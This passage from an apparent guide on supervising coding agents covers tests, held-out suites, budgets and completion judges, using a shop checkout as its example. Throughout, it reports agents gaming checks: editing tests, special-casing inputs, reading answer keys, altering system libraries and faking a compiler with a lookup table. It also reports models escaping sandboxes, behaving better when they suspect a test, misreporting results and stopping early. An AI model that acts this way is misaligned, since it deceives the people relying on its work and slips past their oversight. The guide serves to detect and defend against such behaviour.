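| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction roughly halved Mythos Preview's cheating on code, but the model still cheated in a fifth of its attempts. All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts for each. If so, the instruction changed the outcome of only three of Opus 4.6's attempts. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction than without it. That may be chance, or a warning about shortcuts may lead the model to consider them.

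In related tests, the companies' later models were much less likely to leave their permitted area when they couldn't succeed inside it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, and its November successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

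These figures measure how well a model keeps to its limits, but don't isolate the effect of any sentence in the prompt. They suggest that choosing a newer model can help at least as much as improving the wording. All the figures come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

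A good score may also reflect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, apart from Fable 5.2. Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

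If the result holds up, the system-card figures are harder to interpret. An instruction not to cheat also hints that somebody is watching for cheating, so it might work better in a lab's tests than in the shop's own code. peralice also found that Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which is a good reason not to trust `latency-log.md` without checking it.

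### What a long goal costs

The latency goal has grown from seven words to nearly 200, and two of its clauses already conflict. One allows the agent to edit only files in `services/checkout`, and the other requires it to write a log outside that folder. Any sensible agent will write the log, but to do so it has to decide that the boundary wasn't meant literally. It may decide the same when the benchmark's data keeps it from meeting the latency target. Moving the log into the permitted folder fixes this case.

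Other conflicts appear only during the work. If the slow step is in a database library that the whole shop shares, the boundary rules out the real fix. OpenAI warns that telling an agent to fix one failing checkout test may be too narrow, because the fault may lie in something the checkout depends on. The owner can't foresee every conflict, but she can rank the clauses, for instance by adding that the limits take priority over the 120 ms target and that the agent should ask before crossing one. ImpossibleBench's loosest prompt gave two instructions that couldn't both be followed, without ranking them, and GPT-5 and o3 nearly always broke the one about the specification.

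Agents can also lose track of rules during a long run. Codex retains the goal from turn to turn, but it may lose a rule the owner typed halfway through the session when it compacts the conversation. That is a reason to put lasting rules in the goal. But adding every passing preference makes the goal longer and harder to review, so the owner is less likely to notice a wrong clause.

Agents break some rules however clearly the user writes them. Every prompt in the wording experiment banned changes to the tests, and so did the instructions for the bug fixes. Yet when Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting bug fixes, they changed the tests more than 79% of the time. The warning in Microsoft's study also failed in some runs. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only and restored the originals before scoring, agents could no longer gain by editing them, and they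 still solved the unaltered tasks. Other tricks, such as special-casing, still worked. An owner who can lock the benchmark's files doesn't have to rely on a written rule against changing them, and can use the goal to settle questions that file permissions can't, such as whether "order received" counts as a finished checkout.

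## Choosing the tests and protecting them

Locking the test files is worthwhile only if a wrong program would fail the tests. A program that ships everything free would pass the shop's first two tests even with the files locked, so the owner needs better tests first.

### Testing features together

In the earlier discount example, each feature worked alone and the bug appeared only when a customer used both. If the usual shipping rate is 5, one short test catches it:

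```python
def test_discount_can_take_an_order_below_50():
    order = Order(total=52, discount_percent=10)  # the customer pays 46.80
    assert shipping_cost(order) == 5
```

The owner can't test every combination, but she can start with features that use the same data, such as discounts and shipping, which both depend on the order total. The search box has little to do with the shipping rule, so that combination can wait.

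Zhao and colleagues tried two richer versions of SpecBench's visible suite, one with tests of several features at once and another with combinations about as hard as the held-out ones. When they added such tests, the SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's grew by 25 points.

The database result suggests that the agent could make the features share information but had no failing test to prompt it. But a drop of 26 points is only about three of that task's held-out tests. For the compiler, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests made conflicting demands on tightly connected code. Chance could also explain the compiler result. In runs under the AIDE search program, the gap on that task ranged from 0 to 99 points, so one more run that produced a lookup table could raise a four-run average by about 25 points.

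### Testing that bad input is refused

Requests usually describe what should work, so it's easy to forget what should fail. This test passes only if the program raises an error:

```python
def test_negative_total_is_refused():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        shipping_cost(Order(total=-50))
```

Anthropic's C compiler shows what happens when a large test suite has no tests like this. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel and the game Doom, at a cost of just under $20,000.

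Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because he expected Claude to solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks to prevent it. He also kept the test output short to save space in the context window. Because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests, he added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample.

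Zhao and colleagues then ran the finished compiler on SpecBench's C tests. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Carlini's agents hadn't worked from either suite, so "visible" is only a name here. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all of the gap came from programs that a compiler should reject. The compiler accepted mistakes that programmers rely on compilers to catch, such as a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a variable defined twice, and a `break` outside any loop.

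The agents' main test suite, the GCC torture tests, checks that correct programs produce correct output, but not that incorrect programs produce errors. SpecBench took 150 of its 299 held-out tests from the torture suite, so half of them weren't held out for this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

Zhao and colleagues say the project's agents worked under continuous human supervision, but Carlini says they worked without active intervention and that he improved their tests. Zhao and colleagues also give a higher line count, 186,000, perhaps because the agents kept working on the compiler after Carlini published his account.

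### Generating the inputs

In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule and the computer picks the inputs. In Python, a library called Hypothesis does this:

```python
@given(integers(min_value=5_000, max_value=99_999))
def test_every_order_of_50_or_more_ships_free(pence):
    assert shipping_cost(Order(total=pence / 100)) == 0
```

The test generates totals between 50.00 and 999.99 and tries 100 of them by default. An agent can't store answers to inputs it doesn't know in advance. Program D from earlier, which gives free shipping only to orders of exactly 50 or 80, would almost certainly fail on the first try, because it is wrong for 94,998 of the 95,000 totals.

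The shop's original bug is harder to catch this way because it affects only orders of exactly 50. A test that tries 100 evenly random totals would catch it in about one run in a thousand. Hypothesis tends to try the ends of a range, which helps, but a plain test for an order of 50 catches the bug every time. Property-based tests therefore work best alongside tests of chosen values. Both check only some of the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof could cover all of them.

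Fuzzing is a cruder version of the same idea. It feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and often checks only that the program doesn't crash.

### Comparing with a program that already works

If a trusted program already does the job, it can supply the expected answers:

```python
def test_new_code_charges_the_same_as_the_old():
    for order in last_years_orders:
        assert new_shipping_cost(order) == old_shipping_cost(order)
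```

This suits rewrites, where the new program should behave like the old one, but it also preserves the old program's mistakes. The shop's old code wrongly charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50, so the owner has to leave those orders out of the test. Otherwise, a program that handles them correctly will fail.

Carlini used GCC as his reference when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent had picked a different failing test. The kernel was a single huge job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a test that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the test could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC. The agents could then fix different bugs in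 parallel. Some files failed only in combination, so the agents also had to look for pairs that failed together.

A reference program also gives an agent answers to copy. SpecBench's fake compiler was a table of GCC's outputs. Carlini's compiler calls GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because that part has to fit in 32 kilobytes and Claude's version was more than 60. Carlini calls this cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass, but the same test would fail on a machine without GCC.

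### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

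The project had two unusually good checks from the start. The old Zig code showed what each piece should do, and Bun's test suite was in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million assertions in about 60,000 tests. Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them, and he personally confirmed that the tests were running.

The code had to compile before the tests could help. When told to get everything to compile, Claude put stubs, which are empty stand-ins, in place of functions that had errors. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the behavior stopped within hours.

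Two of these reviewers checked each change. They were also Claude, but in separate conversations, and they saw only the diff and an instruction to assume that it was wrong. One found a serious bug in code that had compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner compared much of the Zig and Rust code himself. He merged the port on 14 May, after the test suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

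By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) and had fixed them all. Sumner describes several:

- One necessary step sat inside a `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from the version that users run. Live reloading broke for some users but worked in the developers' debug version.
- Certain text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.
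- An agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the old code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

The placeholder also exposed a bug that the port had copied from the Zig code. Testing the version that users run would help with the first kind of fault, and searching the diff for placeholders would help with the last. Generated inputs might have caught the odd-byte crash, but only if the generator was written to start them with a particular two-byte marker, which random bytes would produce about once in 65,536 tries.

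After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) around the clock. By July, 100 billion runs had led to around 15 fixes. The next version of Bun also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

Nineteen regressions is few for a change of about a million lines, but it is the team's own count after less than two months. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code was running the Rust version. However, the new Bun had been officially released only in its preview channel, so most of its use may have come from Claude Code.

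Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rewrite like Bun's needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A team with 40 tests lacks the suite and usually the engineer too, so it shouldn't expect similar results.

### Testing the tests

A large test suite can check almost nothing. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files that five coding agents had proposed to open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They searched the added lines for assertions and classed 80.2% of the changes as weak, meaning that they had no assertions or only loose ones, such as a check that the result exists. Strong changes had assertions such as a comparison of the result with an expected value or a check for a particular error.

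The 80.2% overstates the problem, because an edit to an existing file may add no assertion when the file already has plenty. New files are a fairer measure because the whole file counts, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The study has no human-written tests for comparison, and its data come from models several generations old. Its method also doesn't show whether an assertion checks the right thing.

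Banik and colleagues found strong assertions in 18.2% of changes for new features and about 25% of those for bug fixes or testing work. They suggest asking for verification as a separate objective and automatically flagging new test files that contain no assertions. Such a flag takes little effort to add, but an agent can avoid it by writing `assert True`.

Mutation testing is harder to fool. A tool plants small faults in working code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. A fault that no test notices reveals a hole in the suite. Here are four faults it might plant in the shop's corrected code:

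| Planted fault | Tests at 50 and 80 | With a third test at 49.99 |
|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | caught | caught |
| `50` becomes `60` | caught | caught |
| `50` becomes `40` | missed | caught |
| Small orders also ship free | missed | caught |

The two original tests catch half of the faults, and the three together catch all of them. Tests that assert nothing would catch none. Some planted faults don't affect the result, so a person has to look at the ones the tests miss. For example, `> 49.99` gives the same result as `>= 50` if prices are in whole pence. The method is also slow, since a suite that takes five minutes would need almost 17 hours for 200 faults, so it makes sense to plant them only in the code that changed. It also can't reveal a missing feature, such as a check for negative totals, because the tool can only plant faults in code that exists.

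When an agent cheats, its code has more than a small mistake in it. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them as intended. They confirmed successful hacks in 331 tasks, or 18%. In 62% of the 3,632 hacks, the agent passed the tests with code that contained no real logic.

The prompt asked for hacks, so these figures show how weak the tests were but are poor evidence of how often agents cheat unprompted. Even with that prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

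An owner can run the same attack on her own tests before the job starts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this with one agent that looks for ways to cheat and another that repairs the tests. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up programs for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to 0%, and honest attempts passed as often as before. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers many kinds of command-line work, the loop cut the rate only from 50% to 39%.

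The difference probably comes from the tasks. KernelBench's tasks all have the same form, so one repair can protect many of them, while Bercovich and colleagues found that each hack in their collection was specific to one task. For the shop, a second agent that spends an hour trying to pass the suite without computing any shipping charges would probably find the worst holes.

### What the agent may see and change

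Each of the usual protections blocks some kinds of cheating and gets in the way of some honest work:

| Protection | What it blocks | What still works | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | Editing or deleting tests | Special-casing the tested inputs | The agent can't correct an outdated test |
| Held-out tests | Fitting code to known tests | Errors that no test covers | Less feedback while the agent works |
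| Separate scoring environment | Tampering with tools and settings | Tricks inside the submitted code | Set-up done by hand gets lost |
| Removed history and network access | Looking up an existing fix | Recalling the fix from training | Less background and documentation |

Making the tests read-only takes the least effort of these measures, and in ImpossibleBench it barely affected honest work. If a requirement changes, the owner should update the old test before the agent starts. The owner can also give the agent a separate folder for new tests.

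A lock on the test files doesn't protect the programs they depend on. In 428 of the hacks that Bercovich and colleagues collected, the agent replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries. In another 529, it read the source code of the tests or the answer key, which a read-only file still allows. (Some hacks fall into both groups.)

Held-out tests have to stay off the agent's machine and, ideally, off the internet. Jain describes one agent that found a web page showing a benchmark's hidden tests and official fixes. Another obtained the hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its code. Feedback also reveals held-out tests. Once the owner tells the agent that an order of 49.99 should pay for shipping, she needs a new hidden test for the next round.

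Hiding all the tests would be a mistake, because the agents in Microsoft's experiment reproduced much more of the table's behaviour when they had tests to run. SpecBench's database suggests that tests of combined features are especially useful for an agent to see, but they also best expose a program whose features don't work together. The owner can get some of both benefits by writing several combined tests of each kind, showing the agent half and hiding the rest.

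For separate scoring, the owner starts from her own copy of the project on a clean machine and brings in only the folder the agent had permission to edit:

```bash
git clone shop fresh && cd fresh
git restore --source=origin/agent-work services/checkout
pytest tests
```

Changed tests, new settings files and altered system programs all stay behind, but so does anything legitimate that the agent set up by hand. If the agent installed a library without listing it in the project's files, correct code will fail, though it would also have failed on the shop's server.

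Some tricks are part of the submitted code itself, such as an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The owner can block that one by running the program that will ship as a separate process and comparing the text it prints, so a printed 5 won't match an expected 0.

Cursor removed the history and blocked most web access, but it restored the history for scoring and kept package registries (the sites that supply software libraries) open. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of bug fixes in several programming languages, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort and 5.2 at low effort. Opus 4.6 lost only 0.3 at maximum effort, so the restrictions probably did little to hinder honest work on those tasks. The restrictions don't remove every clue that a fix exists. In an ordinary run on a 2019 bug in the program jq, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the machine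 had a newer, corrected copy of jq. It concluded that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Deleting the whole commit history also removes old commits, which often explain why the code is the way it is. Removing only the later commits, as the Qwen Team did in *The Verification Horizon*, keeps those explanations.

A shop fixing a new bug in its own code has no later commits to hide from the agent, so it has no reason to delete its commit history. Blocking most of the web does more to protect passwords and customer data than to prevent cheating, and the agent may need to read documentation. Carlini's agents worked without internet access, but they were writing a C compiler that used only Rust's standard library, and C has decades of published test suites. Connecting the shop to a new payment company would be much harder offline.

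Protection also has to cover accidents. Two minutes into the Bun port, agents sharing a folder began running Git commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands in the instructions and split the agents among four copies of the project. Some of the heaviest tests start about 10,000 processes. He didn't want to rely on instructions to contain the heaviest tests, so he had the operating system limit their memory and processor use, though the machine still crashed several times.

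### When the tests are wrong

All of these protections do harm if a test is wrong, because they stop an honest agent from correcting it. Even well-known benchmarks contain wrong tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

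The 59.4% applies only to the part of the benchmark that OpenAI examined, which was the most suspicious. Even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 are faulty, or one in six of the full set. "Verified" in the benchmark's name refers to an earlier round of human checking, which evidently missed these faults. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is faulty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that an improved release of Terminal Bench revised a similar share, 28 of 89 tasks, after users reviewed them.

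The Qwen Team found the same pattern in its training tasks. The tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Some tests checked something unrelated to the instructions, others required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake, and some instructions referred to a private Slack conversation. So if an agent keeps failing a test, the owner should read the test before concluding that the job is too hard.

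One common safeguard is to confirm that a test fails on the code before the fix and passes after it. The Qwen Team did this for every task, but some bad tests still passed the check. For example, if the original fix contains a spelling mistake and the test checks for that exact spelling, the original fix passes but someone else's correct fix fails. A better safeguard is to have a second person or agent write a solution from the written request, without seeing the original fix, and to investigate any test that a reasonable solution fails.

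The Qwen Team also built an AI judge to look for bad tasks. They compared its verdicts with human labels, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best version scored about 81 at deciding whether tests matched the instructions and about 91 at deciding whether the instructions were clear. A judge this accurate can flag tests for people to review, but it makes too many mistakes to delete them unsupervised.

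A correct test can become wrong when the program changes. One of Bun's tests checked that a deeply nested data file wouldn't crash the program. It used a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. An agent told to make every test pass could have added a pointless limit on nesting. Someone who knew the test's purpose would change the test to use a more deeply nested file.

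## Setting budgets and stopping conditions

An agent can work all night on a test that is wrong, and the owner pays for every hour. A budget caps that loss by limiting the tokens, money, time, turns or attempts the agent may use. A goal can also limit the product, for example to a response time of 120 ms, a maximum file size or a maximum number of changed lines. If the agent runs out of money when the response time is still 135 ms, it has stayed within its budget but hasn't met the goal. The harness can count tokens on any task, but checking the response time requires someone to measure the program.

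### How an agent can meet a limit badly

Anthropic suggests using goals for jobs such as splitting a large file until every piece is under a size limit. Suppose the shop's checkout file has 2,000 lines and the owner sets a limit of 400. The agent can cut the file every 400 lines and let the five pieces call one another. Every file now meets the limit, but a programmer who wants to change the shipping rule has to open five files instead of one. The agent could also squeeze several statements onto each line. The owner wanted parts that people can understand and change separately, so she should add a condition closer to that aim, such as that the shipping tests run without loading any payment code.

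If a developer limits the number of changed lines, the agent may patch one page and leave the same bug in two others. It may also install an outside library, which adds one line to the diff but brings in 20,000 lines of code that somebody has to trust. A latency limit can lead the agent to move work to places the benchmark doesn't measure. If the benchmark times only an online shop's server, the agent can make the customer's phone calculate the total, so the server replies sooner but the customer waits just as long.

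Limits on work have similar loopholes. A turn can include hundreds of commands, so a limit of 20 turns may restrict very little. An agent with permission for three benchmark runs can write its own copy of the benchmark and run the copy any number of times. A token limit doesn't cover the cloud machines the agent rents.

Subagents, which the main agent starts to do parts of the job, can also use tokens unnoticed. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that a main agent with eight subagents means nine agents using tokens at once. Without a shared cap, one runaway subagent can use up a daily quota before noon.

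The easiest way to stay within any of these limits is to do less of the job. In Thaman's benchmark, the model that invented its accuracy figures gave "time constraints" as its reason. An owner who sets a tight budget should therefore tell the agent that an honest report of unfinished work is an acceptable result.

### Who does the counting

In Codex, a budget belongs to a goal, and ordinary software tracks its use. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a reference for programmers who build on Codex, shows a program setting the goal "Finish the migration and keep tests green" with a budget of 40,000 tokens. Codex records both the tokens and the seconds used, but the example limits only the tokens. Raising the budget or pausing the goal preserves the count. A new objective resets it, so an owner who rewrites the goal halfway through also gives the agent the full budget again.

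A goal that reaches its budget becomes "budget-limited" rather than "complete". The model can mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can make it budget-limited. OpenAI says that Codex should then stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any blockers, and identify the next useful step. The model carries out these steps itself. When the feature came out, Willison noted that it seemed to rely mainly on two prompts added by Codex at the end of a turn, one of them for the budget limit. Shi, in a blog post on Codex's source code, lists two more states, "blocked" and "usage-limited", the latter presumably meaning that the user has used up their plan's allowance.

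In Claude Code, the user can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. Claude reports its progress against the clause each turn, and a separate model judges from the conversation whether the run should end. Claude Code also counts turns, time and tokens, which the user can see by typing `/goal`. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude Code uses this count to enforce the clause, and resuming an interrupted session resets it.

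The judging model can return "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", but not "out of budget". If a condition ends with "or stop after 20 turns", the natural result after 20 turns is "met", so Claude Code may well record unfinished work as achieved. The owner can guard against this by asking the agent to finish with a line stating which part of the condition ended the run.

As of late November 2026, Claude Code also has two hard caps, `--max-turns` and `--max-budget-usd`. Both work only in print mode, in which the user starts Claude Code with a single command and it prints the result at the end. There is no turn limit by default. Goals also run in print mode, so the owner can put a cap on one:

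```bash
timeout 8h claude -p --max-budget-usd 20 "/goal ..."
```

`timeout` is a Unix command that ends a program after a set time. It may stop the agent in the middle of an edit, so the agent should work on a copy of the project.

The dollar cap applies to an estimate of spending, which can differ from the bill. Anthropic warns that spending can pass the cap and advises leaving headroom. Spending by subagents counts towards the cap, and once the total reaches it, Claude Code refuses to start new subagents and stops any still running in the background. The count restarts when the owner resumes a session, so a conversation resumed four times under a $20 cap can cost $100.

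Codex's equivalent cap for a main agent and its subagents was still unfinished in September. Vaughan says it first appeared in a test release in August. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample settings file, describes it as under development and off by default. The user sets a token limit, and Codex issues a reminder each time another 10% is used, or at an interval the user chooses.

### The same budget buys different amounts of work

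SpecBench's costs show that it matters whether a budget is set in hours or dollars. Codex and Claude Code runs both averaged about an hour and a half, but a Codex run cost about $51 and a Claude Code run about $3. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex's higher price per token. An eight-hour limit would have affected both agents alike, while a $10 cap would have stopped the average Codex run about a fifth of the way through and left the average Claude Code run unaffected. These averages are rough, because the costs listed for the separate agents add up to about $5,400 less than the stated total.

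The benchmark also capped each agent call at 10 minutes, or 20 for compiler tasks, even when the job was to write an operating system kernel. Its scores therefore measure what agents build in short bursts, and an agent with an uninterrupted day might do better.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark, set a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem when it ran models on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If a run ends at whichever limit comes first, a model that costs $20 an hour gets 15 hours, while one that costs $2 an hour gets the full 72 and spends $144. "Unsolved" then means something different for each model, and neither result rules out a solution at $3,000. If prices halve next year, $300 will buy twice as many tokens, so a score could rise without any improvement in the model.

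The same goes for a report that an agent "couldn't" get the checkout below 120 ms. The owner has learned little about whether the job is possible if the agent stopped after $4, but if it spent $400 and tried eleven different approaches, she should probably check whether the payment company is causing the delay.

### What more steps buy

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and held-out pass rates at every step of their searches and found no reliable decline, as there should have been if agents wrote brittle code first and repaired it later. The average gap for the middle half of the runs never reached zero. OpenCode had the largest gap for most of the search, while Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps that grew late in the search. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap stayed large throughout and often grew.

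The typical gap also depended on the outer program that controlled the agent. It grew late in the search under AIDE and under a simple loop like Huntley's, but stayed flatter under Autoresearch, which keeps whichever version has the best visible score so far.

A program can improve even as the gap grows. If the visible pass rate rises from 80% to 99% while the held-out rate rises from 50% to 60%, the gap grows from 30 points to 39, but the program is still better than before.

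In the team's earlier study of GPU kernels, three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on each kernel for 100 steps. The success rate was higher on the kernels alone than on training a whole model, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real gains and later steps increasingly select exploits.

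Luck could produce a similar pattern. Any measured speedup counted as a success, and a longer search gives measurement noise more chances to produce one. Suppose none of an agent's versions is really faster, but each has a 5% chance of measuring as faster by luck. Without any cheating, 40% of tasks would show a speedup after 10 steps, and more than 99% would after 100. Whatever the cause, apparent successes grew by 31 points more than real ones, and an owner who saw only the kernel timings couldn't have told which successes were real.

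A long run is therefore safer if the owner checks it along the way. She could save the code every hour and run her held-out tests on each version without telling the agent the results. Suppose four successive versions pass 70%, 85%, 95% and 99% of the visible tests, but 55%, 66%, 68% and 61% of the held-out ones. She should keep the third version, and end the run if the held-out rate doesn't recover soon. This procedure would have saved the real compiler in the SpecBench run that produced the fake one. Picking the version with the highest held-out score tends to favour a lucky one, so she should also reserve a few tests for a final check.

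### Agents that stop too soon

Some agents instead stop too early. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu) describes agents that guessed which tests an evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the job finished as soon as those passed. They left unusual inputs untested and the real requirement unmet. On office-style tasks, agents stopped after a few steps and handed back barely adequate work when they could have done much better.

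Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Fu quotes, calls this "agentic laziness". Fu doesn't count it as reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole. But the user still ends up with a passing check and an unfinished job, as happened when the Microsoft agents bypassed libraries.

Fu attributes early stopping to the model guessing how a grader will score it and doing just enough to satisfy that grader. The evidence for this is thin. Fu cites an OpenAI finding that, after training for ability alone, a model mentioned being evaluated 20.6% of the time, up from 2%, on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, which coding tasks resemble more closely. A model might also stop early because it trained on examples of short jobs. Fu says that the cause is unclear and that the problem tends to get worse in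 larger, more capable models, but gives no rates for early stopping.

Fu reports that a crude forced loop and better training examples both help a lot. A goal command is a forced loop, so it should help with early stopping too. But Cursor found that telling a model to keep working also led to more attempts to cheat. Both findings can be true, because an agent that can't stop early may either finish the job or look for a way around it.

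Asking for evidence is a better solution to this than setting a minimum number of turns, which an agent can fill with pointless work. The goal can require the agent to list each requirement, the command that tested it and the output, and to try at least one case that the existing tests don't cover. OpenAI builds a weaker version of this into Codex's continuation prompts, which tell the model to compare the objective with files, test results and other concrete evidence before marking it complete.

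### When another attempt is worth its cost

Another attempt costs money, and it may also produce a false pass, meaning code that passes the check without doing the job. Let p be the chance that the next attempt really succeeds and f the chance of a false pass. Let V be the value of a real success, L the loss from accepting a false pass, and c the cost of an attempt. Then

expected gain = p × V − f × L − c,

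and the attempt is worth making only if this is positive.

Suppose a faster checkout is worth 200 to the shop, a false pass costs 400 in lost orders and repairs, and an attempt costs 10. If 5% of attempts produce a false pass and p is the chance of real success, the expected gain from another attempt is 200p − 20 − 10. Another attempt is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 15%. With a perfect check, p would only need to be above 5%.

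Each failure lowers p, because it makes it more likely that the job is impossible. Say the owner starts out 80% sure that the job is possible. If it is, each attempt really succeeds 30% of the time. If it isn't, no attempt can. With false passes at 5% either way, a possible job fails the check 65% of the time and an impossible one 95% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the job is possible falls to

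(0.8 × 0.65) / (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 73%.

Repeating the calculation gives:

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the job is possible | Chance that the next attempt really succeeds | Expected gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | +18 |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | +14 |
| 2 | 65% | 20% | +9 |
| 3 | 56% | 17% | +4 |
| 4 | 47% | 14% | −2 |

The owner should allow four attempts, because the check has a false-pass rate of one in 20. If it never passed bad work, the same reasoning would justify nine.

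A late pass also deserves more suspicion than an early one. The chance that a pass is a real success is 83% on the first attempt but 41% on the tenth, after nine failures.

Real attempts aren't independent, although this calculation assumes they are. An agent learns from its failures, so p may rise for a while, but it also learns about the check, so f may rise too. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions slightly raised both the pass rate on fair tasks and the cheating rate on impossible ones. The owner has to guess most of these numbers, but she usually has some idea of how bad a false pass would be.

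If a broken checkout would cost her 2,000 instead of 400, even the first attempt has an expected gain of −62, and no budget makes the job worthwhile with that check. If she then reviews every pass at a cost of 60 each, and the reviews catch every false pass, the first attempt has an expected gain of 0.24 × 140 − 0.05 × 60 − 10, or about 21.

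## Judging whether the goal has been met

The last calculation assumed reviews that catch every false pass, and no real reviewer manages that. The completion judge is the person, script or model that decides whether work may stop because the goal is met. Codex leaves the decision to the working agent and Claude Code gives it to a second model, but an owner can add judges of her own. They differ in what they can see and in what could mislead them:

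| Judge | What it can see | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| The working agent (Codex) | Any file, any command's output, its memory of the work | Its own misreading of the request |
| A second model that only reads (Claude Code) | The conversation | The agent's account, or output that the agent left out |
| A script that reruns the check | Whether the commands succeed | Weak tests, or files that the agent changed |
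| A model that inspects the code | The request and the code | Plausible code that fails when it runs |
| A person | All of the above, and what she wanted | Too much to read, and a confident closing message |

### The agent that did the work

Codex's working model has the best access to the evidence, because it can open every file, run every test and refer back to failed attempts. But it audits the work using the same interpretation of the request that guided the work, so it will probably miss a misreading that affected both the code and the tests.

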